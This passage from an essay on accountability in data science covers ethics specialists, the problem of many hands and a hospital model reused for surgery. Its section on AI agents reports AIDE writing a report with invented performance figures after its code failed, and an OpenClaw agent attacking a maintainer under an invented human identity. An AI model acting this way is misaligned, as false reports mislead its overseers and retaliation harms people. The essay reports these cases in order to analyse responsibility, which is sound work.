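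Specialists' own accounts are less encouraging than the job descriptions. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at technology companies with over 1,000 staff and offices in California. They call most of the interviewees "ethics owners", because in these companies "owning" a project means being responsible for it across departments. One spent her time giving talks, running workshops, reviewing products and turning the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guide for screening clients.

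Metcalf and colleagues found that companies approached ethics with three beliefs that had contributed to their problems: that talented staff could handle any task, that technology could solve social problems, and that the market would reward the best solutions. Ethics owners therefore tended to look for toolkits and checklists that engineers would accept and that would not hurt profits. Such tools risk giving "the illusion of completion". Companies that rely on engineers' good character can blame an individual when something goes wrong.

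Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Co-workers were usually friendly, but ethics staff had no authority to insist on changes before a launch and had to rely on persuasion. Reorganisations kept breaking up the relationships this depended on; one intern's team had three bosses in three months.

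Specialists also faced personal risks. One interviewee left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem near a launch, and saw no protection for whistleblowers. Interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. For the specialists interviewed, their employment had moved the risk of speaking up from one employee to another. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the most exposed specialists may be missing from the study.

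Another objection is that once a company has a specialist, everyone else stops looking for ethical problems. In one study, some product teams treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all the work, even though only they understood the model. In the other, a director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. Neither study compared companies with and without specialists, so these people might have ignored ethics anyway.

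Specialists can reply that they do more good when teams involve them early. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had changed the direction of a product by reviewing it at the idea stage, whereas advice given after the model was trained led to a scramble or came too late. But only the organisation's leaders can make early review compulsory.

### The organisation and the problem of many hands

An organisation's leaders set the goals, deadlines and budgets that shape everyone else's choices. The organisation can also pay compensation and change its procedures, which an individual analyst usually cannot do. Mittelstadt argues that ethics codes for individuals draw attention to unethical employees and away from business models that are harmful even when every employee behaves well.

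Yet organisations make it hard to tell who is responsible. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision in different ways that no one person seems to have made it. Cooper and colleagues describe the same problem in machine learning, where one group frames the question and selects the data, another trains the model, and a third monitors it, perhaps using components from another company. A bias can enter with the data and grow when developers choose between models. Developers can also describe a harmful error as a "bug" that nobody could have avoided, since every model makes some mistakes.

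Holding only the organisation responsible does not solve the problem, because, Thompson argues, either all its members are then equally to blame or all are excused. His example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which decided not to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have split the commission. Thompson thinks the decision made the report a poorer guide for future officials.

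He proposes naming people who must monitor how the organisation works and correct its weaknesses, or recommend corrections. If they neglect this, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the harm. These overseers need both independence and knowledge, but the people who know a team best are often its friends. An ethics specialist inside the analytics department might hear about the counselling notes over lunch but hesitate to embarrass a colleague.

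*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) calls for "a concrete division of labor" in response to the same problem. For an analytics project, it could look like this:

| Person | What they do | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Looks for problems in the data and model, writes down the model's limits, reports concerns | Not looking, or hiding what they found |
| Ethics specialist | Assesses the concern and recommends what to do | A careless or late assessment |
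| Manager | Decides, and records the reasons | The decision and its results |
| Senior overseer | Checks that the arrangement works and repairs it | Gaps between the other three |

Dividing the duty can itself create the problem of many hands. The data scientist may look less carefully because a specialist will check, and the specialist may assume that the manager knows the context. Separate duties reduce this danger only if nobody can pass on a concern and forget it. The manager should have to answer each concern in writing by a fixed date, and the specialist should report to someone other than the manager who wants to launch. A charity with one analyst cannot fill four posts, but a trustee could make the decision and an outsider could assess the concern.

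### A model reused for a purpose nobody reviewed

The hospital's attendance score, which the surgical department took over for its waiting list, shows how the arrangement would work.

Everyone involved has an excuse. The data scientist built the model for appointments, and the information officer approved the data for that purpose. A technician sent the scores to surgery because surgery asked for them. The surgical manager assumed that a model already in use must have passed its tests. Cooper and colleagues point out that when people reuse a model, it is hard to separate its makers' duty to state the limits of its use from its users' duty to check that it suits their purpose.

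Under the division of labour, the data scientist would have stated in the model's documentation that nobody had tested the score for choosing surgical patients. The surgical manager could not then have claimed not to know. Without that statement, the two would share the blame. The data scientist might have left the hospital by then, so the duty to monitor the model has to belong to a post rather than a person. The hospital would name an owner for every model in use, who would check each month which departments were receiving scores.

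When surgery appeared on that list, the owner would report it, and the ethics specialist would assess the reuse as a new project. One concern would be the model's higher error rate for patients who needed an interpreter, because a wrong prediction might mean sharing an appointment slot at the clinic but could mean waiting longer in pain for surgery. A more basic problem is that a patient's chance of missing an appointment does not show how urgently they need an operation, so even perfect predictions would be the wrong basis for scheduling surgery. The specialist could recommend that surgery stop using the score and offer reminders and transport instead.

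The surgical manager would make the decision and answer for it to the hospital's board and, if necessary, to a regulator. The senior overseer would have to explain why a technician could send scores to a new department without anyone's approval. The overseer could fix this by requiring the model's owner to approve every new recipient.

### When an AI agent does the analysis

Data scientists notice problems partly because they spend so much of a project preparing the data. AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with many steps, can now clean the data and write the analysis. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, reports that a highly autonomous agent writes its own queries, chooses which sources to join and retrieves more data than it returns, without a person inspecting each action. As agents become more autonomous, they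 reach more data stores, and users can directly observe less of what those stores contain.

At the hospital, an agent asked to predict missed appointments might find the counselling notes, join them to the clinic's tables and return a chart. In the process, it could create the row that identifies the 91-year-old woman, and a data scientist who saw only the chart would not know to report it.

A correct answer does not prove that an agent did the analysis properly. *DSGym* (2026) describes a test in which researchers withheld the data files that three sets of questions were supposed to require. The agents' performance fell by 86.8 per cent on one set but by only 44.4 and 40.5 per cent on the others, so they could answer many questions without reading the data. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) adds that an early mistake may show only several steps later.

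The agent's summary may not reveal the mistake either. Many agents compress the record of their earlier work to save space, and *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that this can remove relevant evidence. Dividing the work among several agents can spread errors between them.

Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested how much the results depend on what the user thinks to ask for. They had two agents, AIDE and MLZero, build models to detect skin cancer from more than 17,000 images labelled by skin tone, then tested the models on 656 other images. Of the four versions of the instructions, the first was a plain request that a dermatologist might make. The second added an instruction to be fair across skin tones, the third specified how to measure fairness, and the fourth also suggested technical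 methods. Each agent ran seven times with each version.

None of AIDE's models from the two simplest versions used the skin tone labels or measured fairness. When the instructions specified a measure, three of its seven models checked for fairness correctly and tried to improve it. When the instructions suggested methods, all seven did. But fairness did not improve, and the models were often little better than guessing for people with the darkest skin. In some runs a software fault stopped AIDE's code from working, but AIDE still wrote a report with invented performance figures.

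Both agents ran on OpenAI models from 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the results are a poor guide to how accurate an agent would be today. A newer agent might check for fairness without being prompted, but the experiment did not test one. Richter and colleagues raise a more lasting concern, which they call a "responsibility gap". A doctor who can build a model without a data scientist may not know which questions a data scientist would have asked.

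None of these 2026 studies measured whether data scientists who delegate analysis to agents notice fewer ethical problems. Researchers could test this fairly easily by hiding a problem, such as the counselling notes, in a data set. Half of a group of data scientists would prepare the data themselves and the other half would use an agent, and the researchers would count how many in each half raise the problem.

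Using agents also makes it harder to say who should be responsible for mistakes. Some legal duties depend on what a competent professional would do. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), as a profession adopts a tool, this standard shifts towards using it, while the duty stays with a person who has limited control. A data scientist might then have to use an agent to meet the standard and still be responsible for thousands of steps that nobody could read.

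Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that in some arrangements nobody can be accountable unless the arrangement changes. They used earlier research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to write 20 diagnostic questions, each checking for a warning sign, and found 17 of the 20 signs in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. Accountability is much easier to assign for a hospital's agent, because the hospital knows who set it up and can refuse to run any agent without a named owner.

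Certificates would also need rethinking. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that it is unclear what a licence certifies when the judgement did not come from the licensed person. One proposal would make professionals strictly liable for any AI work they sign, even if they were not careless. This would revive the objection to holding individual data scientists responsible, since they would answer for choices they neither made nor saw. The same paper suggests certifying the workflow instead, which would suit employers better than individuals because employers decide how much time to allow for checking.

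An agent could notice some privacy problems more reliably than a person. It could check the k-anonymity of every table it makes and stop if k is too low, without getting bored or rushing to meet a deadline. *Same Context, Different Agents* recommends giving agents only the access they need, so the agent could also run under an account that cannot open the counselling notes. But somebody has to decide in advance that the notes are off limits, and in the original project the team discovered the problem only by exploring the data. The hospital would therefore have to make noticing such problems a separate task. Before modelling began, a data scientist could read a list of every source the agent had used and a random sample of rows from the final table, then sign a dated note. The manager who saved weeks by using the agent would have to schedule a day for this review.
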